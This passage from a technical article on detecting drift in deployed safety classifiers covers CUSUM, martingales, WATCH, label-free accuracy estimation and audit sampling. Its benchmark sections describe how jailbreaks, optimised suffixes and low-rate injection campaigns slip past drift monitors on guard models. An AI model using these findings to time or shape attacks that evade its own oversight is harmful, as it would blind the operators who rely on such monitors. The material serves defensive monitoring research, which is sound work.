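| 6 | 1.35% | 1.58 | 3.17 |
| 7 | 1.40% | 0.75 | 3.42 |
| 8 | 1.34% | 1.75 | 4.67 |
| 9 | 1.38% | 1.08 | 5.25, alarm |

No single day is significant at the 5% level. By a standard approximation for normally distributed data, these settings give a false alarm about once every 940 days and detect a fall of this size after about 10 days on average. A one-day test with the same false-alarm rate would take about 52 days to detect the same fall.

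CUSUM adds up deviations from day to day, so it is sensitive to errors in its settings as well as to drift. If the operator sets μ half a standard deviation too high, the average time between false alarms drops from about 940 days to 38. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticizes CUSUM for making very strong assumptions about the data before and after the change.

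### Test martingales

A test martingale also accumulates evidence, but with fewer assumptions about how the data are distributed. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the traffic has changed. If there is no drift, the bets are fair and the gambler's wealth isn't expected to grow, so a large wealth is evidence of drift.

To place a bet on scores, the monitor converts each new score to a p-value, the share of reference scores that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. Without drift, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A simple bet multiplies the wealth by

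1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε lies between −1 and 1 and may depend only on earlier inputs. The factor averages 1 when there is no drift. With ε = −1 the bet is on unusually high scores, and a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 while a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Nine inputs in a row with p = 0.1 would raise the wealth from 1 to more than 20.

The alarm limit comes from Ville's inequality, which states that without drift

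P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. Unlike in an ordinary test, the 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the monitor's entire life, so the operator can check it after every input without correcting for repeated testing.

Rare contamination still takes many inputs to detect. If 1% of inputs come from a new source and score above almost all reference traffic, the average p-value falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. The best constant bet is then about ε = −0.06, and with it the wealth takes about 20,000 inputs to reach 20. The example filter receives that many in half an hour, but the operator wouldn't know the best bet in advance.

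The guarantee also depends on the inputs being exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Daily cycles and long sessions violate this, so a martingale can raise an alarm every afternoon without contradicting Ville's inequality. Estimating the reference values also weakens the guarantee. Leong tested a version that bets on whether scores will exceed a reference mean. In simulations of 500 inputs with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it gave false alarms in at most 0.8% of streams when the mean was known, and in 1.0% to 4.5% when he estimated the mean from 500 scores.

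During a long period without drift the gambler may lose most of the wealth, and must then win it back before an alarm is possible. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this by adding a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every step. The total is

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × (the factor from the latest bet),

and the monitor raises an alarm when R_t reaches c. This gives up the lifetime guarantee for a weaker one, that the average number of inputs before a false alarm is at least c. A value of c = 20,000 would guarantee the example filter an average of only 29 minutes. A guaranteed average of a year requires c = 365 million, but because wealth grows exponentially after a change, the delay only about doubles.

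### Separating mild from harmful shifts

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes using martingales to decide when to retrain a model. In its experiments on wine-quality data, the martingale's wealth grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most under the shift. But an ordinary martingale can also raise an alarm for a harmless shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent such alarms.

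WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs and tracks how far each new input lies from its nearest neighbours. The main martingale tracks the model's error on each new case. When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH trains a domain classifier and uses it to give more weight to the old cases that resemble current traffic. The main martingale then tests whether the reweighted old cases still account for the new errors, and WATCH uses the results from both martingales to diagnose the change.

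| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which reweighting has corrected |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

In an experiment on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of patients without reducing the reliability of the model's predictions. A standard martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for slight changes in brightness but did when 70% of the images had severe changes. On three datasets, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected concept shift after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while a sequential test of the model's error rate needed 537 to 803.

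Every one of those cases had a true label, because the main martingale can't measure an error without one. An operator who has no labels can run only the input martingale, which detects changes without separating the mild from the harmful. (The latest version of the paper also adds an assumption missing from its general theorem. The assumption always holds in the setting that the WATCH algorithm tests, so the experiments are unaffected.)

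Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, manage with a small number of true labels. Another model supplies provisional labels for the remaining inputs, and the true labels correct its bias. Their monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average error since deployment > upper bound on the original error + tolerance.

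They point out that monitors without labels can offer a comparable guarantee only by assuming that the classifier is calibrated in a certain way, which is difficult to check. A practical drawback of their rule is that it averages the error rate over the whole deployment. If the error rate rose by 10 percentage points after a year without change, the average would take about 91 days to rise by 2 points, so the operator would need to restart the average regularly.

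### A benchmark on safety classifiers

Leong's shift-detection benchmark is a rare test of these methods on safety classifiers. He ran a KS monitor on the scores of two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

- harmful prompts reworded by a language model
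- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier.

With 20 random repetitions and two window lengths, this made 800 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the monitor's alarm came after the change and it raised no alarm on a paired stream with no change. The monitor succeeded in 694 trials, the 86.8% mentioned earlier. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so the 106 failures were early or false alarms, not missed changes.

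The average delay, in inputs, depended on both the classifier and the kind of change.

| Classifier | Reworded | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffix | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

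Rewording was among the slowest changes to detect from the two larger models' scores, but it was faster to detect than the suffixes from DeBERTa's scores. An operator therefore can't assume that a monitor tested on one classifier will work equally well on another.

Such large, sudden changes are far easier to detect than a small campaign. Leong also simulated a constant low rate of contamination in DeBERTa's scores and looked for the lowest rate that each method detected at least 80% of the time. That rate was 20% for the KS monitor and 4% for CUSUM. At 12% contamination, CUSUM detected every change, after an average of 88 inputs, while KS detected 55% of them, after an average of 1,421 inputs.

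Much of this gap probably comes from the KS monitor's window of 100 scores. With windows that small, the ordinary 5% limit is 19 percentage points, barely less than the largest difference that 20% contamination can cause. CUSUM had no such window and could add up evidence over thousands of inputs. A KS test with 10,000 scores per window could detect a much lower contamination rate. The simulation also favoured all the methods by starting them at the moment of the change and by drawing the contaminated scores from an idealised bell curve.

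Two runs of nominally the same experiment gave contradictory false-alarm rates for CUSUM on the mixed harmless traffic. The rate rose to 100% in one run and only from 6.1% to 6.6% in the other. Leong hasn't reconciled the two results and doesn't claim that CUSUM is robust. The 4% figure is a good reason to try CUSUM, but an operator would have to check its false-alarm rate on real traffic first.

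Martingale methods did not clearly outperform the KS test. With equal reference data, the KS monitor needed an average of 27.5 inputs to detect drift, while the betting test, a martingale method, needed 35.7. Another martingale kept false alarms at or below 1% for all four classifiers without being tuned for each one, but it detected 20% contamination in Llama Guard's scores only 13% of the time, compared with 97% for KS.

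MMD on embeddings detected all 120 changes Leong tried it on, each at the first check after the change, when the window held 100 new inputs and no old ones. Its delay of 100 inputs can't be compared with the KS delays, which include windows that still held some old inputs. MMD's false-alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, measured on only 30 drift-free windows per classifier. Its delay was the same for every kind of change, so it didn't indicate how serious a change was.

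Leong's benchmark is a single-author preprint, and its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one. The software cut every text at 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two thirds of the long texts. In a sample of the reworded prompts, 14% to 20% were refusals by the model asked to reword them. The monitor still detected the long texts, so an alarm is weak evidence of harm. Leong did not measure whether the classifiers became less accurate. The monitor did much worse in his separate test of deliberate evasion.

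### Measuring a monitor's own detection limit

Published detection rates depend on the window, the traffic and the classifier, so an operator needs to measure them for the monitor in use. An injection trial does this by adding known inputs to recorded traffic at increasing rates, much as Leong did in his simulation and Sandoval and Topcu with their simulated campaigns.

1. Set aside several weeks of accepted traffic that played no part in choosing the reference or the alarm limits, and keep the inputs in their original order.
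2. Collect several families of test prompts, such as known jailbreaks, harmful prompts in other languages and harmful prompts that the filter is known to miss. Add a harmless family, such as a new subject, to see how often the monitor raises alarms for nothing.
3. Fix all the monitor's settings, then replay the recorded traffic unchanged and count the false alarms.
4. Replay it again with a randomly chosen share of inputs replaced by prompts from one family, starting at a random time. Run the new prompts through the live filter to get their scores and embeddings.
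5. Repeat this many times at each of several rates, for example 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%, with both sudden and gradual starts.
6. Count a detection only if the alarm comes after the injection starts and within a fixed time, and the same stretch of traffic without the injection raises no alarm.
7. For each family, report the smallest rate that the monitor detects in at least 80% of runs, the median delay at that rate and the false-alarm rate.

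Twenty runs at each rate are too few to estimate detection precisely. If the monitor detects 16 of 20 injections, its true detection rate could be from 58% to 92%, whereas detecting 160 of 200 narrows the range to 74% to 85%. Leong's betting test raised no false alarms in 40 drift-free streams, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8.8%.

Results for different families should stay separate because they can differ greatly. Suppose the operator of the example filter tests the flag rate every hour against a large reference, adjusted for the time of day, with a limit that allows one false alarm a year. If the inputs are independent, the smallest injected rates that this monitor detects in a given hour 80% of the time are as follows.

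| Share of the injected prompts that the filter flags | Smallest detectable rate | Injected prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 2,900 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 77,000 |
| None | 19% | 190,000 |

The monitor is most sensitive to prompts that the filter already blocks. Prompts that the filter always lets through change the flag rate only by displacing ordinary traffic, and they would have to outnumber the filter's normal harmful traffic by 19 to 1 before the monitor reliably raised an alarm within the hour.

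## Deciding whether an alarm means lost accuracy

An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the size of a drift indicator is a poor guide to whether the classifier has become less accurate. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) compared two indicators, KS tests and PSI, with models' actual errors on eight public datasets, using rolling windows of 50 inputs. Both detected the shifts easily, but didn't track the fall in performance and gave too many false alarms. Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself without labels, and each depends on an assumption about what the shift left unchanged.

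### Why unlabelled data cannot determine accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that such an assumption is unavoidable. Even if an operator knows exactly p(x,y) for the old traffic and p(x) for the new traffic, many labelling rules p(y|x) for the new traffic fit that knowledge, and the classifier's accuracy depends on which one is true. For an arbitrary classifier, accuracy is identifiable, meaning that the data allow only one value, if and only if the operator's assumptions single out one rule.

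Suppose there are only two types of prompt, one that the example filter flags and one that it passes, and that the flag rate rises from 1.445% to 2.39%. Label shift and covariate shift can each explain the rise exactly, so its meaning depends on which one is assumed. Under label shift, the harmful share of prompts has doubled, while the filter's catch rate and false-positive rate have stayed the same. Under covariate shift, the flagged type makes up a larger share of prompts, while the proportion of harmful prompts within each type has stayed the same.

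| Per million inputs | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23,900 | 23,900 |
| Harmful and flagged | 19,000 | 15,713 |
| Harmful and missed | 1,000 | 495 |
| Harmless and flagged | 4,900 | 8,187 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 96.9% |
| Precision | 79.5% | 65.7% |

The operator sees the same 23,900 flags in both cases, but misses have doubled in one and hardly changed in the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves, where any method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

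If the labelling rule may change, unlabelled data cannot put an upper bound on the loss. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) injected several kinds of drift into about 590,000 payment transactions. A combination of drift indicators detected covariate shift and mixed drift in every monitoring window but did not detect concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

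### Estimating accuracy from confidence

One can assume that the scores are still calibrated on the new traffic. Average confidence is then an unbiased estimate of accuracy and approaches the true value as the window grows, as Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2025).

The operator of a filter for rare harms needs the catch rate more than the accuracy, and can estimate it in the same way. A flagged input with score s adds s to the expected number of harmful inputs caught and 1 − s to the expected number of false positives. A passed input with score s adds s to the expected number of misses. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses this approach, called confidence-based performance estimation, to estimate the F1 score of a classifier of astronomical objects.

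Suppose the example filter has a decision threshold of 0.5, and one day's traffic falls into four groups by score. The fourth column applies if the scores are calibrated. The last two columns show what we would find with labels if the scores were overconfident.

| Score | Inputs | Verdict | Expected harmful | True harmful share | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4,450 | Flagged | 4,005 | 80% | 3,560 |
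| 0.55 | 10,000 | Flagged | 5,500 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | Passed | 200 | 20% | 400 |
| 0.0003 | 983,550 | Passed | 295 | 0.1% | 984 |

With calibrated scores, the estimate agrees with the filter's usual performance:

estimated catch rate = (4,005 + 5,500) / 10,000 ≈ 95%.

With overconfident scores, the true figure is much lower:

true catch rate = (3,560 + 4,500) / 9,444 ≈ 85%.

The operator would still calculate a catch rate of 95%, because the scores are the same in both cases. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is only 0.23 percentage points, which would look excellent in a calibration test. Most of the traffic scores near zero, so a tiny error there can hide many misses. If only the lowest-scoring group were miscalibrated, the true catch rate would already be 89%.

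Kivimäki and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for these estimates from how much the number of correct verdicts would vary by chance if every score were calibrated. In this example, the same calculation for the misses gives a 95% interval of about 450 to 540. The interval excludes the true number, 1,384, because it accounts for chance variation but not for miscalibration.

In their experiments with two-class models and artificial covariate shifts, average confidence often beat more complex estimators, though the ranking depended heavily on the case. The estimate's error often rose in proportion to the calibration error. They also point out that earlier researchers had mostly tested such estimators on thousands of inputs at a time, while a practical monitor may have only hundreds. For the example filter, 500 inputs would contain about five harmful ones, too few for a useful estimate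 of the catch rate.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents PAPE, a method for two-class models on tabular data that tries to restore calibration before averaging the scores. PAPE estimates how much more common each kind of input has become, weights the old labelled inputs accordingly, and recalibrates the scores on the weighted data. Kivimäki (2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of all the methods compared in tests on more than 900 combinations of models and US census datasets. It has no guarantee under concept shift or for kinds of input that never occurred in the old data, and a new jailbreak could well be such an input.

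### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require calibrated scores, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It has two steps:

1. On labelled validation data, find the confidence cut-off for which the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate.
2. On new traffic, use the share of inputs below the same cut-off as the estimated error rate.

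The example filter gives wrong verdicts on 0.545% of inputs, so 5,450 of every million validation inputs would fall below the cut-off. If 8,000 of a million current inputs fell below it, the estimated error rate would be 0.8%. ATC assumes only that the number of inputs below the cut-off continues to match the number of errors, not that the filter gets those particular inputs wrong.

The next table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the datasets that Garg and colleagues tested. They corrected the confidence values by temperature scaling before estimating accuracy.

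| Data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, added corruption | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Non-living objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Non-living objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was the better method on all six datasets. However, it was wrong by an average of 7.1 points on CivilComments, which tests toxic comment detection and is the closest of these datasets to a safety filter's traffic. The errors were largest when the test images showed new subtypes of the old classes, a change similar to a filter receiving a new kind of harmful prompt. Garg and colleagues also use a simple model to show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the most clear-cut inputs disappear from the traffic.

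ATC also counts false positives and misses together, and the example filter has ten times as many false positives as misses. The operator could set a separate cut-off for passed inputs, but many misses have the same near-zero scores as ordinary harmless prompts. The count is also too unstable for a sensitive alarm in some streams. It gave Sandoval and Topcu a false alarm in all 90 of their drift-free runs.

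Another method, difference of confidences, estimates current accuracy by adding the change in average confidence to the original accuracy. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar format, it would estimate a small improvement because average confidence rose by 0.1 points, even though misses rose about twentyfold.

### Learned error estimators

The operator can also train a second model to predict which of the classifier's outputs are wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains this error estimator on half of a labelled calibration set and uses the other half to choose two cut-offs, one for the true error and one for the estimated error. The cut-offs are chosen so that inputs with an estimated error above its cut-off usually have a true error above its own. In production, the monitor tracks the share of inputs above the cut-off for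 estimated error. The method assumes that the estimator can still pick out errors after the traffic changes.

Suppose an error estimator for the example filter marks 985 of the 985,550 passed inputs each day, including 200 of the 500 misses. If misses of the same kinds double, the number of marked inputs rises to 1,185, which a daily test would easily detect. If the extra 500 misses instead come from a jailbreak the estimator doesn't recognise, the number stays at about 985.

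Zhang and colleagues note that methods of this type often need many inputs. Pouget and colleagues introduced the Suitability Filter in 2025 to address a related problem. Sandoval and Topcu describe it as a gate for drops in accuracy across a whole dataset. Garg and colleagues' result applies here too, so a pass is reliable only if some assumption connects the new data to the labelled data.

### Disagreement between models

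Two classifiers trained on the same data from different random starting points usually agree on familiar inputs. One method therefore estimates the error rate on new inputs as the rate at which the two disagree. In tests by Garg and colleagues, this method was more accurate than average confidence on corrupted ImageNet photographs, but its estimates were off by an average of 17.9 points on Amazon reviews and 16.7 on CivilComments. The method can't detect errors when both classifiers make the same mistake.

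Detectron, the method of Ginsberg and colleagues described earlier, assumes that errors are more likely where new versions of a classifier can easily learn to disagree with the original. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 successor, D3M, which uses a three-stage Bayesian test with guarantees for both false alarms and detections.

Nguyen and colleagues adapt the idea to prior-fitted networks, models for tabular data that receive labelled examples along with each new case and need no retraining for a new task. Their method, CALD, works as follows:

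1. Set aside a small labelled sample of old inputs, called the anchor set.
2. Record the network's predictions for a batch of new inputs.
3. Briefly retrain the network's last part to predict the anchor labels correctly while contradicting its own recorded predictions.
4. Measure the remaining prediction loss on the anchor set.
5. Raise an alarm if this loss is unusually low compared with the results for batches of old inputs.

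A low loss is the warning sign because the two training goals conflict less when the batch is unfamiliar. If the batch resembles the anchor set, contradicting the predictions interferes with getting the anchor labels right, so the loss stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the network can contradict the predictions with little effect on the anchor set, so the loss can fall. When there is no drift, the chance of an alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of old batches used to set the limit. With 99 old batches and α = 5%, the bound is 6%.

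On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms for benign ones. But Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for their main comparison partly using data they knew had shifted, so the bound on false alarms doesn't cover those results. Their theory of detection also applies only to extreme shifts. Its main condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it, although they found the predicted pattern of interference on nine of them.

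The method responds to unfamiliarity, which is only a proxy for error. If users ask for something harmful in words that the classifier confidently treats as ordinary, the batch will look familiar. The method also can't detect a change in the correct labels alone, because the inputs look as familiar as before.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV), uses learned error estimates both to correct a guard model and to monitor it. Because each verdict can be wrong in only one way, RCV uses two of the internal-state probes described earlier, one to detect harmful items that the guard passed and another to detect harmless items that it blocked. When a probe's estimate indicates that a verdict is probably wrong, RCV reverses it.

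The monitor also uses the probes' estimates to detect drift. For each verdict, it counts the items whose estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5, and separately those below 0.95. It accumulates evidence that these counts are increasing, much as CUSUM does. The average estimated error equals the true error rate only if the probes are calibrated on current traffic. Sandoval and Topcu note that drift can undo this calibration, so they refit the probes after every alarm.

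The test of the monitor used the simulated campaigns described earlier, which came from ten categories of harm excluded from the probes' training.

| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median injected share at first alarm | False alarms in drift-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

At the rate the campaigns grew, RCV's median alarm came about 1,200 items before the KS test's. Both monitors' alarm limits were set to allow false alarms in up to 30% of drift-free runs, and RCV came much closer to that maximum than the KS test did. Its earlier alarms may therefore reflect a more sensitive limit as well as a better indicator.

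RCV's alarms indicate which kind of error is increasing. All ten categories mainly caused misses, and every first alarm came from the counts for passed items. In two further campaigns made of harmless items that the classifier blocked, every first alarm came from the counts for blocked items, at a median injected share of 5.7%. But none of the campaigns was a harmless change of subject, so the experiment doesn't show whether RCV would raise an alarm during one.

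In a separate experiment, Sandoval and Topcu followed each alarm with an audit, labelling 300 items to update the probes and another 300 to test the update. They accepted the update if, compared with before the drift, the catch rate had fallen by no more than five percentage points and the false-positive rate had risen by no more than five. If the update failed, they could add 300 labels at a time, up to 1,200. This process repaired 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt, and used a median of 600 labels, including those for the test. With every available label, up to 3,720 in one episode, it repaired 87.

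Compared with the old probes, the accepted updates raised the measured catch rate in 44 of the 79 episodes, left it unchanged in 27 and lowered it in 8. The median change was 1.4 points. A 300-label test contains few harmful items, so the standard error of each measured catch rate was 3 to 7 points, about as large as the five-point tolerance. The count of 79 therefore doesn't mean that the monitor found 79 serious losses and the updates reversed them.

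If a repair fails, the next step is to retrain the classifier, which Sandoval and Topcu did in one episode. The retrained classifier with new probes passed a larger test of 2,820 items, but so did the original classifier with refreshed probes. The original repair was therefore probably better than the smaller test had indicated.

The two campaigns mentioned at the start raised no alarm and so triggered no audit. Each came late in a series of attacks on the same system. After each repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the latest category of harm to the reference traffic. By the last campaigns, injected material made up 42.5% of the reference in one series and 54.4% in the other, and the new category did not change the monitored counts. An operator can avoid relying on alarms alone to trigger audits by also labelling a random sample on a fixed schedule.

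### Chest X-rays through the arrival of COVID-19

The start of a shift is easy to identify when a campaign is injected, but harder to identify in real drift. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al.) compares drift detection with the performance of a classifier fine-tuned to recognise 14 conditions. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the emergence of COVID-19 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The images came with radiologists' reports, which made it possible to check the classifier's answers.

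The drift signals did not reliably track accuracy. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a later study of monitoring for chest X-rays, cites this work as evidence that signals from the images and the classifier's outputs can react differently from its overall performance. One plausible reason is that a new disease changes which patients have X-rays and what their lungs look like, but a classifier may still recognise the conditions it was trained to find. Another is that overall performance can hide a loss in one condition or one group of patients.

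Labels from real deployments can also be inconsistent. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* notes that chest X-ray data differ between sites in equipment, disease rates and annotation methods. A change in how reports are converted into labels could lower measured accuracy even if the images and the classifier stay the same. A filter's operator faces the same problem when the written policy or the team of reviewers changes, and can check for it by having the current reviewers relabel some old prompts.

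### Choosing inputs for an audit

After an alarm, labelling even a few hundred inputs can answer questions that no unlabelled indicator can. A simple random sample is inefficient because normally only one in 1,970 inputs that the example filter passes is a miss. Labelling only the strangest prompts finds errors faster but doesn't show how common they are.

The operator can combine the two approaches by dividing the traffic into groups and labelling a random sample from each. If group g contains N_g inputs, and reviewers find m_g misses among the n_g that they label, then

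estimated misses = Σ_g N_g × m_g / n_g.

Suppose the operator divides a day's 985,550 passed inputs into three groups. The first contains the prompts that a domain classifier ranks as most typical of the new traffic. The second contains the other prompts that scored just below the decision threshold, and the third contains the rest.

| Group | Inputs | Labelled | Misses found | Estimated misses |
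|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of new traffic | 20,000 | 400 | 24 | 1,200 |
| Just below the decision threshold | 5,550 | 300 | 9 | 167 |
| Everything else | 960,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The first group probably contains between 810 and 1,750 misses, well above the usual 500 for all traffic. If the filter still catches 9,500 harmful inputs a day, its catch rate is about 87%, based on the estimated misses. With 1,200 labels, the operator has confirmed that the shift is harmful and has 33 examples to help repair the filter.

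An audit of this size is much less useful for ruling out harm. Even with no misses among 500 inputs from the last group, the group's miss rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 5,760 misses a day. If the first two groups had also produced no misses, the operator could conclude that those groups contained fewer misses than feared, but not that the catch rate was still 95%.

To estimate the catch rate, the operator also needs to label some flagged inputs, because the filter may now be catching fewer harmful prompts and flagging more harmless ones. The groups must not depend on the new labels. If reviewers find a cluster of harmful prompts and then label more prompts from it, they need to treat the extra labels separately or account for those prompts' higher chance of selection.

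### Tracking errors with a few labels

If labels keep arriving after the audit, the operator can test repeatedly for a harmful shift. The alarm rule of Zhang and colleagues, given earlier, adapts one from Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) that uses only inputs with true labels. With a chosen probability, the original rule's lower bound on the average error since deployment holds at every time step, so the operator can check it after each batch without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. The rule requires no assumption about the type of shift, but the labelled inputs must be representative of current traffic.

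The uncertainty in the original error rate can delay alarms considerably. With n labelled inputs, a simple upper bound on that rate that holds with probability 1 − δ is

observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose the filter missed 15 of 300 harmful inputs in the reference sample, a miss rate of 5%. For δ = 5%, the formula adds 7.1 percentage points to that rate. With a tolerance of two points, the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the current miss rate exceeds 14.1%. An exact binomial bound reduces this threshold to about 9.6%. Even then, if the true miss rate rose to 15%, a single test would typically need around 120 labelled harmful inputs to raise an alarm, and repeated testing would need more. If 1% of inputs are harmful, collecting 120 of them would take a random sample of about 12,000.

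In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the provisional labels can come from a language model acting as a judge. At each step they calculate

estimated error = η × (provisional error on unlabelled inputs) + (true error on labelled inputs) − η × (provisional error on labelled inputs),

where provisional error is the error rate measured against the judge's labels and η sets how much the estimate relies on them. Suppose η = 1 and the filter disagrees with the judge on 1.5% of unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, it disagrees with the judge on 1.4% and with human reviewers on 0.9%. The estimated error is then 1.5% + 0.9% − 1.4% = 1.0%. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

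In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gain over using true labels alone was modest. They used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step and allowed a false-alarm probability of 25% unless they stated otherwise.

| Task | Error passes the tolerance | Alarm with provisional labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
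| Answering increasingly difficult questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

On the image task, a monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For question answering, a better judge helped more than the method's other refinements. When the monitor adjusted η from past data, the average alarm came at step 509 with the smallest judge and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

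A judge also helps less with errors it shares with the filter. If both classify a new jailbreak as safe, the provisional labels don't reveal the error, and only human reviewers who happen to label one of those prompts can find it. The inputs that humans label must therefore include a random share of the traffic that both models classify as safe.

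## How a decision threshold goes stale

A filter's decision threshold can become wrong even if the filter still ranks prompts as well as before. The operator chooses the threshold to meet a goal, such as limiting complaints or reviewers' workload, and each way of choosing it relies on some quantity staying the same.

### What each rule assumes

Suppose the operator considers a miss K times as costly as blocking a harmless prompt. If the scores are calibrated, flagging a prompt with score s is the cheaper choice when sK ≥ 1 − s, so the threshold should be

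t = 1 / (1 + K).

With K = 4 this gives t = 0.2. Other operators cap the false-positive rate and pick the score that only, say, 0.5% of harmless validation prompts reach. A team with a fixed number of reviewers may instead flag as many prompts as it can read.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Cost ratio, applied to calibrated scores | The costs and the calibration, which depends on the class mix |
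| Cap on the false-positive rate | The scores of harmless inputs |
| Minimum catch rate | The scores of harmful inputs |
| Minimum precision | The scores within both classes, and the class mix |
| Review capacity | The volume of traffic and the overall distribution of scores |

A change in the inputs can make one operator's threshold wrong but not another's when the two were chosen to meet different targets. If harmful prompts become rarer, a threshold chosen to cap the false-positive rate still does so, but one chosen to keep precision above a minimum may not.

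An early public example comes from ORES, a service that scored Wikipedia edits for vandalism. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017) warns developers that a score of 0.955 does not mean a 95.5% chance that an edit is damaging. To catch 90% of damaging edits on the English Wikipedia, a tool needed a threshold of only 0.09, which selected 23% of all edits for review. The post announced that tools would be able to request a threshold by its goal, such as "at least 90% recall" (recall is the share of damaging edits caught), instead of relying on a short list of preset thresholds.

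The figures in the post also show why storing a number is risky. A threshold of 0.148 caught 91% of damaging edits according to the old statistics, but almost the same threshold caught 84% according to the new ones. Although the post doesn't say whether the model or only its test results had changed, a tool with 0.148 hard-coded would have missed its target either way. Requesting whichever threshold meets the target solves this problem when the developers publish new statistics, but not when the traffic changes, because the statistics describe previously labelled edits.

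### A changed class mix

Suppose the share of harmful prompts in the example filter's traffic falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the prompts within each class look the same as before.

| Per million inputs | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 9,500 | 950 |
| Harmful and missed | 500 | 50 |
| Harmless and flagged | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Flag rate | 1.445% | 0.59% |
| Precision | 66% | 16% |

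Label shift leaves the false positive and false negative rates unchanged. But five of every six flagged prompts are now harmless, up from one in three, so a mitigation that once seemed proportionate may now be too severe.

The scores have also lost their calibration. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is harmful equal the prior odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the evidence from the input itself. Label shift leaves the evidence unchanged, so correcting a calibrated score s only requires the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

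r = [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

s′ = rs / (rs + 1 − s).

In this case r = (1/999)/(1/99) ≈ 0.099, and a score of 0.5 now means a probability of harm of about 0.09. To flag only prompts that are at least 50% likely to be harmful, the operator must raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.91. The same correction is often necessary at launch. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and its scores are calibrated for that mix, a score of 0.5 means a probability of only 1% in traffic that is 1% harmful.

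The correction can have surprising consequences. Assume the four groups of scores from the earlier example of confidence-based estimation were calibrated, and set K = 4, so the threshold is 0.2. After the harmful share falls to 0.1%, a day's traffic looks like this:

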